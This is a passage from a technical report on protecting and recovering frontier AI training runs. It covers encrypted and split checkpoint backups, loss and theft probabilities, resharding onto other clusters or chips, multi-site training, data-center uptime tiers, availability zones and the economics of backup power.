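If a single key protects every backup, anyone who steals it can read them all, and if it is lost, nobody can. Key splitting divides the key into shares so that a set number of them, and no fewer, can rebuild it. The standard method is Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key is 7. The operator picks a random slope, say 5, and draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7. Each of three custodians receives one point on the line: (1, 12), (2, 17) or (3, 22). Any two points determine the line, and therefore the key. One point alone fits a line for every possible key, so a single custodian learns nothing about the key. Real systems do this with remainders of very large numbers,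 and use a curve instead of a line if rebuilding the key should take three or more shares.

Splitting a 14 TB checkpoint this way would produce three shares of 14 TB each. Erasure coding takes less space. The operator cuts the encrypted checkpoint into two 7 TB halves, A and B, and computes a third piece that has a 1 wherever the bits of A and B differ and a 0 wherever they match. Any two of the three pieces can rebuild the checkpoint. The three pieces total 21 TB, compared with 42 TB for three full copies, and sending them all over one 100 Gb/s link takes 28 minutes instead of 56. Erasure coding alone protects against loss but not theft, because without encryption the site with piece A would hold half of the checkpoint in readable form.

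### Getting the copies out and keeping them

The link to the backup site is itself a risk, because a 100 Gb/s line that carries a checkpoint in 19 minutes could carry a thief's 4-bit copy of the model in 40 seconds. The line should therefore lead only to the backup vault and pass through encryption hardware that software on the cluster cannot bypass. For the links they allow between facilities, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryptors in series, from different suppliers, so that one flawed product does not expose the traffic. They leave open whether this is enough against a state attacker over long distances. They also leave open how to provide spares for encryptors that "fail closed", which shut down the link when they break. While the link is down, new checkpoints cannot reach the vault, so the newest copy there becomes increasingly out of date.

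A data diode makes the link one-way by using a fiber connection with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. RAND recommends diodes for sending monitoring logs to a separate network. On a backup link, a diode prevents a hacker inside the vault from sending the checkpoints out over the link or using it to reach the training cluster. But the vault also can't use the link to confirm that a file arrived intact, so the sender has to include spare data for repairing errors, and the vault's staff have to report failures by another route. Restoring a checkpoint also needs a separate path.

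Network attacks can't reach tapes or drives stored on a shelf. But these are the slowest option, and someone could steal them each time they are moved, so the data on them also needs to be encrypted.

None of this stops someone with an administrator's password from deleting the backups. Write-once storage does, because it blocks everyone, including administrators, from changing or deleting data until a set date. Locked checkpoints use up space quickly. A 100 Gb/s link can deliver 77 checkpoints a day, over 1,000 TB, so an operator would probably lock one a day and overwrite the others. Thirty locked checkpoints take up 420 TB. If each checkpoint has its own encryption key, the operator can make a locked one unreadable before the set date by destroying its key.

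### Loss and theft in numbers

Suppose that each backup site has a 5% chance of destruction and a 2% chance of theft over some period, and that what happens at one site has no bearing on the others. These percentages are only for illustration. With three full copies, the operator loses the checkpoint only if all three sites are gone, but a thief needs to rob only one:

Loss: 0.05³ = 0.0125%

Theft: 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%

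With a two-of-three split of both the data and the key, either kind of failure takes at least two sites:

Loss: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.73%

Theft: 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12%

| Arrangement | Data stored | Chance of loss | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 14 TB | 5% | 2% |
| Two full copies | 28 TB | 0.25% | 4% |
| Three full copies | 42 TB | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Two-of-three split | 21 TB | 0.7% | 0.1% |
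| Three-of-five split | 23 TB | 0.1% | 0.008% |

Theft here means getting a readable model, so the full copies in the table are either unencrypted or stored with their keys. The two-of-three split is less likely than a single copy to be lost or stolen. A three-of-five split lowers both risks further and needs hardly any more storage, but the operator has to find and guard five sites.

Where the key shares are stored matters as much as where the data is stored. If three sites each hold a full encrypted copy and one share of a two-of-three key, losing two sites makes the third copy unreadable. The chance of loss is then 0.7%, the same as for the split, so storing the extra data doesn't reduce the risk. Key shares are tiny, so they can be stored separately from the data. With three full encrypted copies and a three-of-five key held at five other sites with the same odds of loss and theft, the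 chance of losing the checkpoint is about 0.13% and the chance of theft is about 0.0005%.

These figures leave out the training site, which must hold a complete working copy throughout the run. If it also has a 2% chance of theft, the total chance of theft is 2.1% with a two-of-three split and 7.8% with three full backups. Splitting the backups adds very little risk of theft, but it can't reduce the risk at the training site.

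The example's weakest assumption is that destruction and theft at each site are independent of those at the others. If 5% of each site's destruction risk has a common cause, the chance of losing three full copies rises about twentyfold, from 0.01% to 0.26%, while the chance of losing the two-of-three split rises only from 0.7% to 0.9%. Theft is more likely to have a shared cause, because one company usually runs all of its vaults with the same software and administrators. If half of the theft risk is shared, the split's chance of theft rises from 0.12% to about 1%.

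Keeping backup sites far apart makes it less likely that one disaster will destroy every copy, but if the sites share a password, one stolen password could still expose them all. To make the risk of theft more independent between sites, the operator needs different staff and suppliers at each one. Odds that assume independent thefts mean little against a coordinated attack on all the sites.

### Lost keys, insiders and tampered copies

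At SL5, RAND recommends having no way to recover a lost key, because an attacker could also use any recovery system to get in. Losing the key then means losing the data permanently. This is a serious weakness for a backup, since an attacker who can't reach the vaults could make every copy useless by destroying the keys. Splitting the key among custodians helps, because the backup can still be opened if one of them loses a share. It doesn't add a back door, since the shares are the normal way to open the backup. The custodians should replace a missing share promptly, though, and should not all work in the building whose destruction the backup is meant to survive.

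RAND's limit of 20 people who can copy weights is meant to reduce the risk from insiders. Some experts insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless access of any kind is limited to a few dozen people at most, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. A backup system brings in more people, such as vault staff and couriers. If the checkpoint is encrypted before it leaves the cluster, none of them handles a readable model, and a thief would have to recruit several custodians instead of one.

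Heavily secured backups do little to prevent theft if less secure copies exist elsewhere. In *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

An attacker might also alter a backup, for example to plant hidden behavior in the restored model. To detect this, the training site computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, and signs it with a key that the vault does not have. RAND recommends a similar check for security software, with staff frequently comparing the running copies to a read-only "gold image". The signature should also cover the checkpoint's date and step number, so nobody can pass off an old checkpoint as the latest one.

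A valid signature proves only that a checkpoint has not changed since the cluster saved it. If a faulty chip or an intruder corrupted the checkpoint before then, the signature will still be valid. Write-once storage should therefore also hold some older checkpoints.

### The 3-2-1 rule and restore drills

The common 3-2-1 rule of thumb for backups is to keep three copies of the data on two kinds of storage, with one copy off site. For a training run, that could mean keeping the latest checkpoint on the cluster's drives, another copy on tape in a different building, and a third in another region. Using two kinds of storage protects against a shared defect, such as the firmware bug that made drives read-only in Meta's 32,000-GPU job.

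The rule is designed for accidents and does not cover theft. It also counts a copy across town as off site. For a frontier model, the offsite copy should be encrypted and kept in another region, and at least one copy should be offline or write-once. The operator can also replace the single offsite copy with a two-of-three split.

A backup that nobody has restored may not work, so government standards pair backups with tests. The *Data Backup and Recovery Standard* from Washington State's technology agency (WaTech) is meant to help agencies document and test their backup and recovery work. *DR Capability Considerations*, from the US agency that runs Medicare (CMS), calls for a test of the recovery plan before a system goes into use and regular exercises afterward.

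In a full drill for a training run, staff would fetch the pieces from the vaults, assemble the key from the custodians' shares, decrypt the checkpoint and check its signature. They would then load it on other machines and train for a few dozen steps. If the model's error follows the same course as in the original run, the checkpoint is complete. A sudden spike suggests that some of the optimizer state is missing. Checking the files alone could miss this if the cluster never saved that state. The drill also shows how long the custodians take to respond, which may well be longer than the transfer takes. Because the drill creates another readable copy of the model for a few hours, it needs a site as secure as the original and the same approvals as any other copy.

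It is hard for outsiders to judge how far frontier laboratories do any of this. Meta and ByteDance have described how often they save checkpoints and how quickly a run restarts, but their accounts do not establish whether a copy exists in another region, who holds its keys or whether anyone has restored it. RAND interviewed 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies for its report, and senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but both documents set out what companies should do, not how any company actually backs up its checkpoints. Some secrecy is justified because publishing the locations of backups would show attackers what to target. But a laboratory could publish its recovery point and the date of its last full restore without revealing where the copies are.

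## Can an interrupted run resume on another cluster?

A training run can resume on another cluster, even one with a different number of machines, if its checkpoint has survived. Developers already take most of the necessary steps whenever they add or remove GPUs. After the loss of a site, however, the run also needs several things that are not in the checkpoint.

### Data, code and random numbers

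*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes how ByteDance saves and reloads its runs. Besides the weights, optimizer state and data position, the checkpoints include the step number, the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random number generators.

Several processes read training documents of different lengths from different sources and collect them in a buffer until there is enough text to fill the model's input window. To save the run's position in the data, the checkpoint has to record how far each process has read and what is in the buffer. Without this information, the resumed run would skip some text or train on it twice. A few lost buffers would hardly matter, but a run that lost its position entirely could repeat a large part of its data.

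The checkpoint contains the file paths of the training data but not the data itself, so those paths work on another cluster only if the operator has put a copy there. *Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team at Ant Group, 2025) describes Ling-Plus, a model with 290 billion weights trained on 9 trillion tokens (word fragments). At 4 bytes per token, that is 36 TB, which takes 48 minutes to send at 100 Gb/s. The team also reports that datasets and checkpoint backups can reach petabytes. One petabyte takes 22 hours to send at that speed, or nine days at 10 Gb/s. Listing the files can also be slow. Listing 190 million of them one at a time took over six hours, which the team's software cut to about ten minutes by working in parallel.

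The operator can copy most of the data to another region before training starts, because it doesn't change during a run. The code does change during a run, as ByteDance's many deliberate restarts show. The second site therefore needs the version that was running when the cluster saved the checkpoint, with the same settings and software libraries.

Restoring the random state matters less. It lets engineers repeat a run exactly, but a fresh sequence of random numbers should produce an equally good model. The exception is when random numbers set the order of the training data, because a new order could repeat text the model has already seen.

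### Fitting the checkpoint to a new layout

Each GPU normally saves the part of the model that it holds, so the files reflect how the cluster divided the work. In one of ByteCheckpoint's tests, four GPUs share each layer of a 70-billion-weight model, and eight such groups hold ten layers each. The cluster runs 75 copies of this 32-GPU arrangement, for a total of 2,400 GPUs. If the new cluster divides the model differently, the saved pieces have the wrong shapes and the training software stops with an error. Converting the pieces to fit the new division is called resharding.

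Suppose four GPUs each hold 2,048 of a matrix's 8,192 columns, and the new cluster splits the matrix across eight. Each new GPU needs 1,024 columns, so the third needs columns 2,049 to 3,072, the first half of what the second old GPU held. ByteCheckpoint keeps an index of where each saved piece belongs in the full matrix and where its bytes are stored. Each new GPU looks up the columns it needs and reads only those.

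*Universal Checkpointing* (Lian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) describes another approach, in which software joins the pieces of a checkpoint into complete matrices and the new cluster splits them to fit its own layout. Without a common format, a team with ten possible layouts would need 90 converters (10 × 9). The format leaves out the 16-bit working copy of the weights, which the software can recompute, so a trillion-weight checkpoint shrinks from 14 TB to 12 TB. The conversion happens only when the layout changes, and saving takes no longer than before. Developers used the system to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, and Microsoft's Phi-3.

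Resharding used to be a separate job, which at ByteDance took 31 minutes on average before a training run could resume. *DynaTrain* (2026) gives two minutes for halving the number of GPUs that share each layer of a 70-billion-weight model. The time grows in proportion to model size, so a trillion weights would take 29 minutes. ByteCheckpoint reshards while loading. Moving a 70-billion-weight model from 2,400 to 4,800 GPUs took 62 seconds for the weights and optimizer state, and 401 seconds with the data position included, because only some of the machines hold the data position and the others have to wait. PyTorch's distributed checkpointing tool, on which ByteCheckpoint is built, can reshard weights and optimizer state but not the data position. On a small video model, PyTorch's tool took 75 seconds and ByteCheckpoint took 16.

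Faster methods are little help after a disaster. *LiveR* (2026) reports changing a job's layout on 32 GPUs in under six seconds, but only while the job is running.

The replacement cluster can also be much smaller than the original. A 14 TB checkpoint would fill the memory of 175 GPUs with 80 GB each, and training needs additional memory for intermediate results. If a smaller cluster has enough memory for both, it can process the same batch of text in several rounds before each update. The model learns the same way, but training on a tenth of the GPUs takes about ten times as long.

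### Moving to another type of chip

After a disaster, the available chips may be of a different make. The Ling team trained Ling-Plus on five hardware configurations, which it does not name. The last column of this table compares their peak speeds:

| Device | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory | 8-bit training arithmetic | Number equal to 10,000 of device D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
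| A | 370 | 64 GB | No | 26,700 |
| B | 120 | 96 GB | No | 82,400 |
| C | 312 | 80 GB | No | 31,700 |
| D | 989 | 80 GB | Yes | 10,000 |
| E | 147 | 96 GB | Yes | 67,300 |

A replacement cluster can therefore have as many chips as the original and still be several times slower. Differences in memory per chip change how many chips are needed to hold each copy of the model, so the checkpoint needs resharding. A run that uses 8-bit arithmetic on device D would have to switch to a wider format on A, B or C.

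The software may have to change too. Training code relies on kernels, small programs written for particular operations on particular chips, and on a compiler that translates the rest. *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that AMD's chips now offer a serious way to train models without Nvidia's software. But methods that depend on Nvidia's kernels or its 4-bit formats may need new kernels, converted data and retesting.

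Even correct software gives slightly different results on different chips, because computers round after each addition, and chips and layouts add numbers in different orders. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Fixing the order is not enough, because vendors also round intermediate results differently. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) found that most results of a matrix multiplication still differed between two vendors' chips when both added blocks of numbers in the same order.

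*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that these differences can be removed. Training an 8-billion-weight model for 200 steps gave bit-for-bit identical results on AMD and Nvidia chips. The method checks whether the chip's fast addition was exact and redoes any addition it can't verify. In larger tests on AMD chips, this made each training step 12–61% slower than in ordinary 4-bit training. That is too slow for the rest of a long run, which doesn't need identical results to produce a good model. But a short exact comparison would help engineers tell whether a difference comes from rounding or from a mistake in the new code.

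Such mistakes do occur. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a project on thousands of chips in which the model's loss, a measure of its error, differed substantially between two hardware platforms. The engineers fixed the problem before the full run began. Ant Group's team warns that even tiny errors can add up over a long run. The team had better results with a later model in its series, for which *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports an average difference in loss of no more than one-thousandth between Nvidia's Hopper chips and others. Porting the code and comparing the platforms is therefore best done before a disaster, while the original cluster can still provide the reference results.

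Some systems can also mix chip types within one cluster. *Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs* (2025) describes a system that saves each layer separately, so it can divide the layers differently when the available mix of GPUs changes.

### Restarting a reinforcement-learning run

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. GPUs called rollout workers run copies of the model to generate the attempts. An agent's attempt may involve many actions in an environment, such as a simulated computer, and calls to tool servers that run code or search documents. A trainer then updates the weights and sends them to the rollout workers.

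An ordinary checkpoint saves the trainer but not the unfinished attempts, which are worth keeping after a small failure. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes RobustRL, which restarts only the failed part of the system and keeps the attempts in progress, whereas ByteRobust restarts the whole job and loses them. *Belayer* (2026) also recovers half-written answers token by token, but this reduced the added training time by only another 3.46%.

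When a whole site is lost, the operator can discard the unfinished attempts, since the restored model can generate new ones. Rebuilding the environments and tool servers is harder. The second site needs their software images, test data and passwords, and any tool that depends on an outside service must be able to reach it from the new location. If a tool behaves differently after the move, the model may get different scores for the same actions, which changes what it learns.

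Changing chips also creates a problem specific to reinforcement learning. The trainer recalculates each token's probability under the model, and rounding can make its result differ from the rollout worker's. As Rhyner and colleagues explain, the model then learns from samples that, according to the trainer's calculations, came from a slightly different model. Using one vendor's chips for rollouts and another's for training could increase the difference.

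### Training at several sites at once

If a run is using several sites, the remaining sites may be able to continue after one is lost without restoring a checkpoint. In synchronous multi-campus training, the sites combine their gradients at every step, as replicas within one campus do. This gives the same result as training at a single site, but requires very fast links between sites. A trillion-weight model has 2 TB of 16-bit gradients. With five sites connected in a ring and 20-second steps, each site would have to send about 1,280 Gb/s even if the transfer fully overlapped with computation. If a site is lost, the others stop until the software removes it from the group.

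DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) needs far less bandwidth. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then shares the change in its weights. If a weight starts at 0.50 and three sites change it to 0.56, 0.53 and 0.59, the average change is +0.06. An outer optimizer then updates the shared weight using this average and the direction of earlier changes.

The original version still made every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team at Google, 2026) removes that wait. The team divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step while training continues. A program called the syncer combines the changes from whichever groups of chips, or learners, have sent theirs, and gives a missing learner a weight of zero. In the example above, if the third site drops out, the average change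 becomes +0.045 and training continues.

The team compared this method with ordinary training that can drop failed chips, using a 5-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens. The failure tests simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds overall. The bandwidth figures are also simulated and come from Google's announcement of the work, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026).

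| Measure | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth needed across 8 data centers | 198 Gb/s | 0.84 Gb/s |
| Goodput with frequent failures | 58% | 88% |
| Average text score, no failures | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| Average text score, frequent failures | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Knowledge test after post-training, no failures | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| Math test after post-training, no failures | 23.8 | 35.4 |

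Google's announcement compares the 88% with 27%, but the 27% is for ordinary training that cannot drop failed chips. The quality penalty appears small, although the last two rows differ by much more than the averages, in opposite directions. In a smaller model, vision scores were somewhat lower with 16 learners than with eight.

The team also trained a 12-billion-weight model with eight learners in four US regions, over links of 2–5 Gb/s. Training ran about as fast as in a single data center, and more than ten to twenty times as fast as ordinary training over the same links. The team calls the comparison with ordinary training "somewhat contrived", since nobody would attempt ordinary training at that scale without reserving more bandwidth. A frontier model could be 80 times larger. The team reports that its method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, but it compared quality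 only up to 9 billion weights.

A fire or missile that hits a site could destroy part of the syncer as well as the learner. The syncer runs on ordinary servers, with one part for each learner, and the design assumes that this part survives when the learner fails. If both are lost, the run would probably have to resume from a checkpoint, which the team keeps as a last resort for extreme failures. Each learner reads its own share of the training data, so after a permanent loss the operator has to reassign the data that the lost learner had not read.

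A replacement site can join later by copying the weights and optimizer state from a healthy learner. This needs much more bandwidth than normal training, because the other learners have to wait if the copy takes longer than 24 steps. At 20 seconds a step, that limit is eight minutes, so copying the 12 TB of state for a trillion-weight model takes 200 Gb/s. Google's design also allows different generations of its own chips to train together, so the replacement site can use a different generation from the others.

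### How much capacity is left

If a run uses five equal sites and loses one, it keeps 80% of its throughput, so the remaining work takes 1.25 times as long (1 ÷ 0.8). A run with 60 days left would need 75 days. In general, losing one of n equal sites multiplies the remaining time by n/(n − 1), assuming the other sites are unaffected.

| Equal sites | Speed after losing one | Time to finish 60 days of work | Extra capacity needed to keep full speed |
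|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 60 days plus the wait for a replacement | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 120 days | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 75 days | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 67 days | 10% |

If a replacement for the fifth site arrives after 30 days, the other four will have done 24 days' worth of work by then, and the run will finish six days late. If the run had used a single site, losing it would have delayed the finish by 30 days. Spreading the run across sites therefore shortens the delay even when the operator has no spare chips, though an event that hits two of the five sites would leave 60% of the throughput.

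### What takes longest

Suppose the operator has a free cluster of the same chips in another region, with the training data and code already there. Fetching a 14 TB checkpoint takes 19 minutes at 100 Gb/s. Resharding might take up to half an hour, and starting a very large job about ten minutes, so training could resume in about an hour. With a 10 Gb/s link, resuming would take about four hours.

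This estimate is the sum of separate measurements, and a first attempt would probably take longer. ByteCheckpoint's tests used a working storage system, Meta measured restarts on its existing cluster, and Google simulated the hardware failures. None of the three tested whether a team that lost a site could resume a frontier-sized run at another.

Poor preparation adds to the delay. Copying a petabyte of training data takes most of a day at 100 Gb/s, and porting the code to an unfamiliar chip could easily take weeks. But if no chips are free, the wait for new capacity is longer than all these delays. Rebuilding a campus like Abilene takes around two years, so a faster backup link would barely shorten recovery for an operator with one site and no reserve.

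The operator may get chips fastest by taking them from its own less urgent work, such as research experiments, or from the clusters that serve users. Taking over serving clusters leaves less capacity for users, and the Ling team notes that high-performance chips are in heavy demand at peak hours. Before any interruption, the operator should test the training code on these machines and decide which jobs it would stop. Otherwise the chips may be free within minutes, but engineers may spend days getting the run to work on them.

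## What do uptime tiers and availability zones promise?

Moving a run to another cluster takes a long time if no chips are free, so operators would much rather keep the original site running. Two common labels describe how reliably a site or cloud service should keep running. An uptime tier grades the power and cooling equipment at one site. An availability zone is one or more data centers in a cloud region that have their own power and networking and are meant to fail independently of the region's other zones. Both labels are about accidents and help little in judging how a site would fare in an attack.

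### Tiers I to IV

The Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centers, created its four tiers in the mid-1990s. A Tier I site needs a dedicated space for the computers, its own cooling, a UPS and a generator (Uptime Institute, 2021). Tier II adds spare components, such as an extra chiller. Tier III adds a second path for power and cooling, so staff can shut down any component for maintenance without stopping the computers. At Tier IV, the computers also keep running through any single unplanned failure.

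The Uptime Institute's *Tier Certification* page and a summary by the equipment maker Siemens give more detail:

| Tier | Equipment | Main power paths | During maintenance | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | N | One | Site shuts down | Site is affected |
| II | N+1 | One | Site shuts down | A failed component may affect the site, a failed path will |
| III | N+1 | One active, one alternate | Computers keep running | Computers may stop |
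| IV | N remains after any failure | Two, both active | Computers keep running | Computers keep running |

A hall that needs ten chillers would have eleven at Tier II, all on one set of pipes, so replacing a main valve stops the cooling. Tier III adds a second set of pipes, and staff switch to it before they start work. If the active pipes burst, the hall may still overheat before anyone can switch. At Tier IV, both sets are in use, in separate compartments, and ten chillers still work after either set fails.

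Most data centers follow Tier III, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Understanding data center tier classifications*. An Uptime Institute executive explains there that Tier III spares technicians from working on live electrical equipment. Tier III designs may still contain single points of failure.

Sales material often attaches availability percentages to the tiers. Flexential's *Data center tier comparison* gives 99.671% for Tier I. HPE's *Data Center Tiers* gives 99.982% for Tier III, which allows 1.6 hours of downtime a year, and 99.995% for Tier IV, which allows 26 minutes. The Uptime Institute dropped such figures in 2009 because how staff run a site can greatly affect its availability, however good the design. A tier describes what the equipment can do. Estimating downtime also requires failure rates and repair times, which differ from site to site.

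A certificate may not apply to the finished building, because the Uptime Institute certifies a site's design, construction and operation separately. Only the construction certificate involves a test in which the site loses its outside power. The institute claims that builders make mistakes in carrying out more than 85% of designs, although it sells the inspections that find these mistakes.

### What causes real outages

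*Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47% of operators had an outage with a noticeable impact in the past three years, down from 74% in 2020. Power was the main cause of 56% of operators' most recent such outages, and no other cause reached 15%. That share was 45% a year earlier, but only 85 operators answered the question this time, so the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower.

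Many power outages start in the backup equipment itself. For *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) asked 129 operators to name up to three of the most common causes of their power outages. UPS failures came first at 39%, followed by transfer switches, which move the load from the grid to the generators, at 34% and generators at 28%.

These figures do not show that a site would be better off without backup power. The institute expects a resilient site to have its own supply, so it does not count a grid failure as the cause of an outage. When the grid fails, the operator has an outage to report only if the generators don't start, and then attributes the outage to the generators.

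Spare equipment is already common. In the survey, 44% of operators mostly used 2N for their power equipment and another 40% used N+1. Yet 89% of those who had an outage thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. One of the ten major outages of 2025 that Donnellan and colleagues list began with a mistake during cooling maintenance at a CyrusOne data center and disrupted financial trading worldwide for 11 hours. In South Korea, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were removing it from a government facility, and the fire permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data.

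The survey ran in April and May 2026, soon after the strikes in the Gulf, but its published list of causes has no category for physical attack. It therefore provides almost no evidence about drone attacks, though it is good evidence about maintenance mistakes and worn-out batteries.

### Standards that also grade physical protection

TIA-942, a standard from the US-based Telecommunications Industry Association, also has four levels. It covers more than the Uptime Institute's tiers do, including a site's location, architecture, fire safety and security. TIA (2026) counts over 1,000 certifications in more than 800 data centers. The association is preparing an addendum on AI, due in mid-2027. The topics announced for it are cabling, cooling and electrical systems, and don't include protection against attacks.

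The international standard ISO/IEC 22237 developed from the European standard EN 50600 and treats availability and protection separately. TÜV NORD's *ISO/IEC 22237 Data Center Standard*, a guide by a German certification company, describes four availability classes similar to the tiers. The highest is fault tolerant "except during maintenance". While staff are servicing one path, a fault on the other can stop the site, so an insider with the maintenance schedule would know when a single act of sabotage would be enough to stop it.

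The protection classes cover unauthorized access, intrusion, fire, internal conditions such as humidity, and external events. For intrusion, the barriers must delay an intruder longer than the guards need to stop them. If a fence takes one minute to cross and a door three minutes to break, guards who need eight minutes to arrive are too slow. The operator has to install barriers that add more than four minutes of delay or station the guards closer. This test is sensible for intruders on foot but not for drones, which a fence doesn't delay.

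The standard's list of external events includes floods, earthquakes and explosions, but the owner decides which protective measures are necessary, based on its own risk analysis. Two sites could therefore hold the same certificate even though only one has walls that would survive a nearby explosion. In the analysis, the owner scores each event from 1 to 4 for probability and for impact. Any loss of a critical service gets the top impact score, so an hour's outage scores the same as the destruction of the building. TÜV NORD, which sells its own more detailed list of criteria, complains that the standard does not specify which measures a given risk requires, and that certificates from different auditors are hard to compare.

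None of these ratings covers several failures at once. Tier IV covers one fault at a time, but an attacker can hit both power paths in one night. Each tier rating also applies to a single site, so two Tier IV data centers in the same city can both go down if the city loses its water or comes under attack.

### How separate are availability zones?

Cloud providers protect against the loss of a single site by grouping data centers into zones. Amazon Web Services normally gives each region at least three zones, many kilometers apart but within about 100 kilometers of each other. Light takes half a millisecond to travel 100 kilometers through fiber, so a database can copy each change to another zone before confirming it. Copying between continents would take much longer.

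Many multi-zone services keep a copy of their data in each of three zones and confirm a change once two of them have it. If one zone fails, the other two still form a majority and the service continues. If two fail, the software in the last zone cannot determine whether the others are down or merely unreachable, so it stops accepting changes to prevent conflicting versions. These services can therefore survive the loss of one zone but not two, as customers in the Gulf found in March 2026.

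How many copies a customer gets depends on the product. At Amazon Web Services, the main cases are:

| What the customer uses | Where the copies are | Survives loss of a zone | Survives loss of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | One zone | No | No |
| Disk attached to a machine | Several copies in one zone | No | No |
| Standard object storage | At least three zones | Yes | No |
| Database with the multi-zone option | Two or three zones | Yes | No |
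| Copy in another region | Wherever the customer chooses | Yes | Yes, if the customer set it up in advance |

The default can be weaker elsewhere. Microsoft's basic storage option keeps all three copies of the data in one data center, and the customer has to choose a different option to spread the copies over several zones.

A training checkpoint in standard object storage would survive a fire in one zone, but the GPUs would not, because a large cluster normally sits in a single zone to keep its connections short. Serving can be spread across several zones, but the others can take over a failed zone's work only if they have enough spare capacity. With three equal zones, this means each must normally run at no more than two-thirds of capacity. If each is 90% full, the other two together have spare capacity equal to 20% of one zone. They can take on only about 22% of the failed zone's load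 (20 ÷ 90), so most of its users get no service. Leaving a third of the GPUs idle is expensive, so AI services are probably less well prepared for the loss of a zone than ordinary websites.

Zones also share software, so a single defect can disrupt several of them despite their separate buildings and power supplies. In October 2025, a defect in the system that manages network addresses for one of Amazon's databases spread wrong records and caused failures in the many services that depend on that database.

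### Why a training campus may buy less

An operator can claim high availability for a site whose power supply does not meet even the lowest tier. Microsoft claims 99.99% for its Atlanta site, which is between the percentages that vendors attach to Tiers III and IV. But the GPUs there have neither a UPS nor a generator, and Tier I requires both.

Microsoft describes the site as "capable of achieving" 99.99% but gives no outage record. It says only that the GPU fleet lacks backup power, so data storage, network equipment and pumps may still have some. The site has energy storage, but Microsoft describes it as a way to smooth swings in the GPUs' power demand, not as a backup.

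Other AI operators have chosen differently, such as with gas-fired generation at Abilene and the diesel generators planned for Project Rainier. Donnellan and colleagues report that some large, unnamed training sites were built quickly, with relatively little resilience and designs like those of cryptocurrency mines. More recent evidence points to a trend toward higher levels of resilience, such as Tier III.

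The argument for leaving out backup is that an outage costs a training run only hours, while duplicate equipment costs money all year. Suppose that backup equipment raises the yearly cost of a site by a share f, and prevents outages for a share d of the year. Without it, the operator would waste the share d of what the site costs. The equipment is therefore worth buying only if:

d > f

A grid connection that works 99.9% of the time is out for 8.8 hours a year, so d is 0.1%. For a campus like Abilene, perfect backup would be worth 0.1% of $32 billion, or $32 million over five years. At one gigawatt, that is $32 per kilowatt, but diesel generators alone cost hundreds of dollars per kilowatt. Backup that added 1% to the cost of the site would have to prevent 3.7 days of outages every year to break even.

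Leaving out backup power also saves time. Microsoft lists faster construction among its reasons for doing so, and Donnellan and colleagues describe long delays for generators and UPS systems. A campus that opens a month earlier gains 720 hours of computing, about as much as it would lose to outages in 82 years on a grid with 99.9% availability.

The calculation treats every hour of outage alike, which understates the harm from short outages. A one-minute power cut stops every GPU, and the run then has to restart from its last checkpoint. A grid with 99.9% availability could have one 8.8-hour outage a year or, at the extreme, 526 one-minute outages. If restarting the servers and repeating the lost work takes an hour each time, the run would lose about ten hours a year in the first case and 22 days in the second. A few minutes of battery power would avoid nearly all of the 22-day loss, so batteries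 may well pay for themselves at a site where generators do not.

An outage at one site can also stop work at others. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes a network of sites supporting one training job. If a job ran synchronously across Atlanta and Wisconsin, a power cut in Atlanta would also idle the GPUs in Wisconsin. If the two sites were the same size, this would double the GPU time lost.

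### Where the argument is weaker

For serving users, an hour of computing is worth more than the hardware costs, since the operator loses revenue and perhaps customers. If it is worth v times as much, the condition becomes:

v × d > f

With v at 10, the same 8.8 hours a year would justify spending 1% of the site's cost on backup instead of 0.1%. Spare capacity at another site could also serve as backup. According to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, the Atlanta site is meant for serving models as well as training them. Microsoft could send users to its other data centers and keep Atlanta for training, but only while those data centers have spare capacity.

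The case for less redundancy also depends on power coming back within hours. An attack that destroys large transformers could leave the site without grid power for months. A 60-day outage would take up 3.3% of a five-year period, so it would justify spending up to 3.3% of the site's cost to prevent it, or about $1 billion at Abilene. If the chance of such an outage is only one in ten, that limit falls to about $100 million. Nobody knows the real chance, and it could change quickly in a war.

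Backup equipment would earn that money only if it survived the attack and could run for the full 60 days. Generators beside the substation might be destroyed with it, and they wouldn't help if the chillers or computer halls had been hit. But a campus with no second supply is easier to shut down, because an attacker only needs to destroy the grid connection.

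## How long can a gigawatt campus run without outside power or water?

A gigawatt campus with a full set of diesel generators can usually run for a day or two before its fuel runs out. A campus with its own gas plant can run for months, but only while the pipeline keeps delivering gas. GPUs with no backup, like those at Microsoft's Atlanta site, stop almost immediately. Even with power, a campus that can't get rid of its heat must shut down within minutes.

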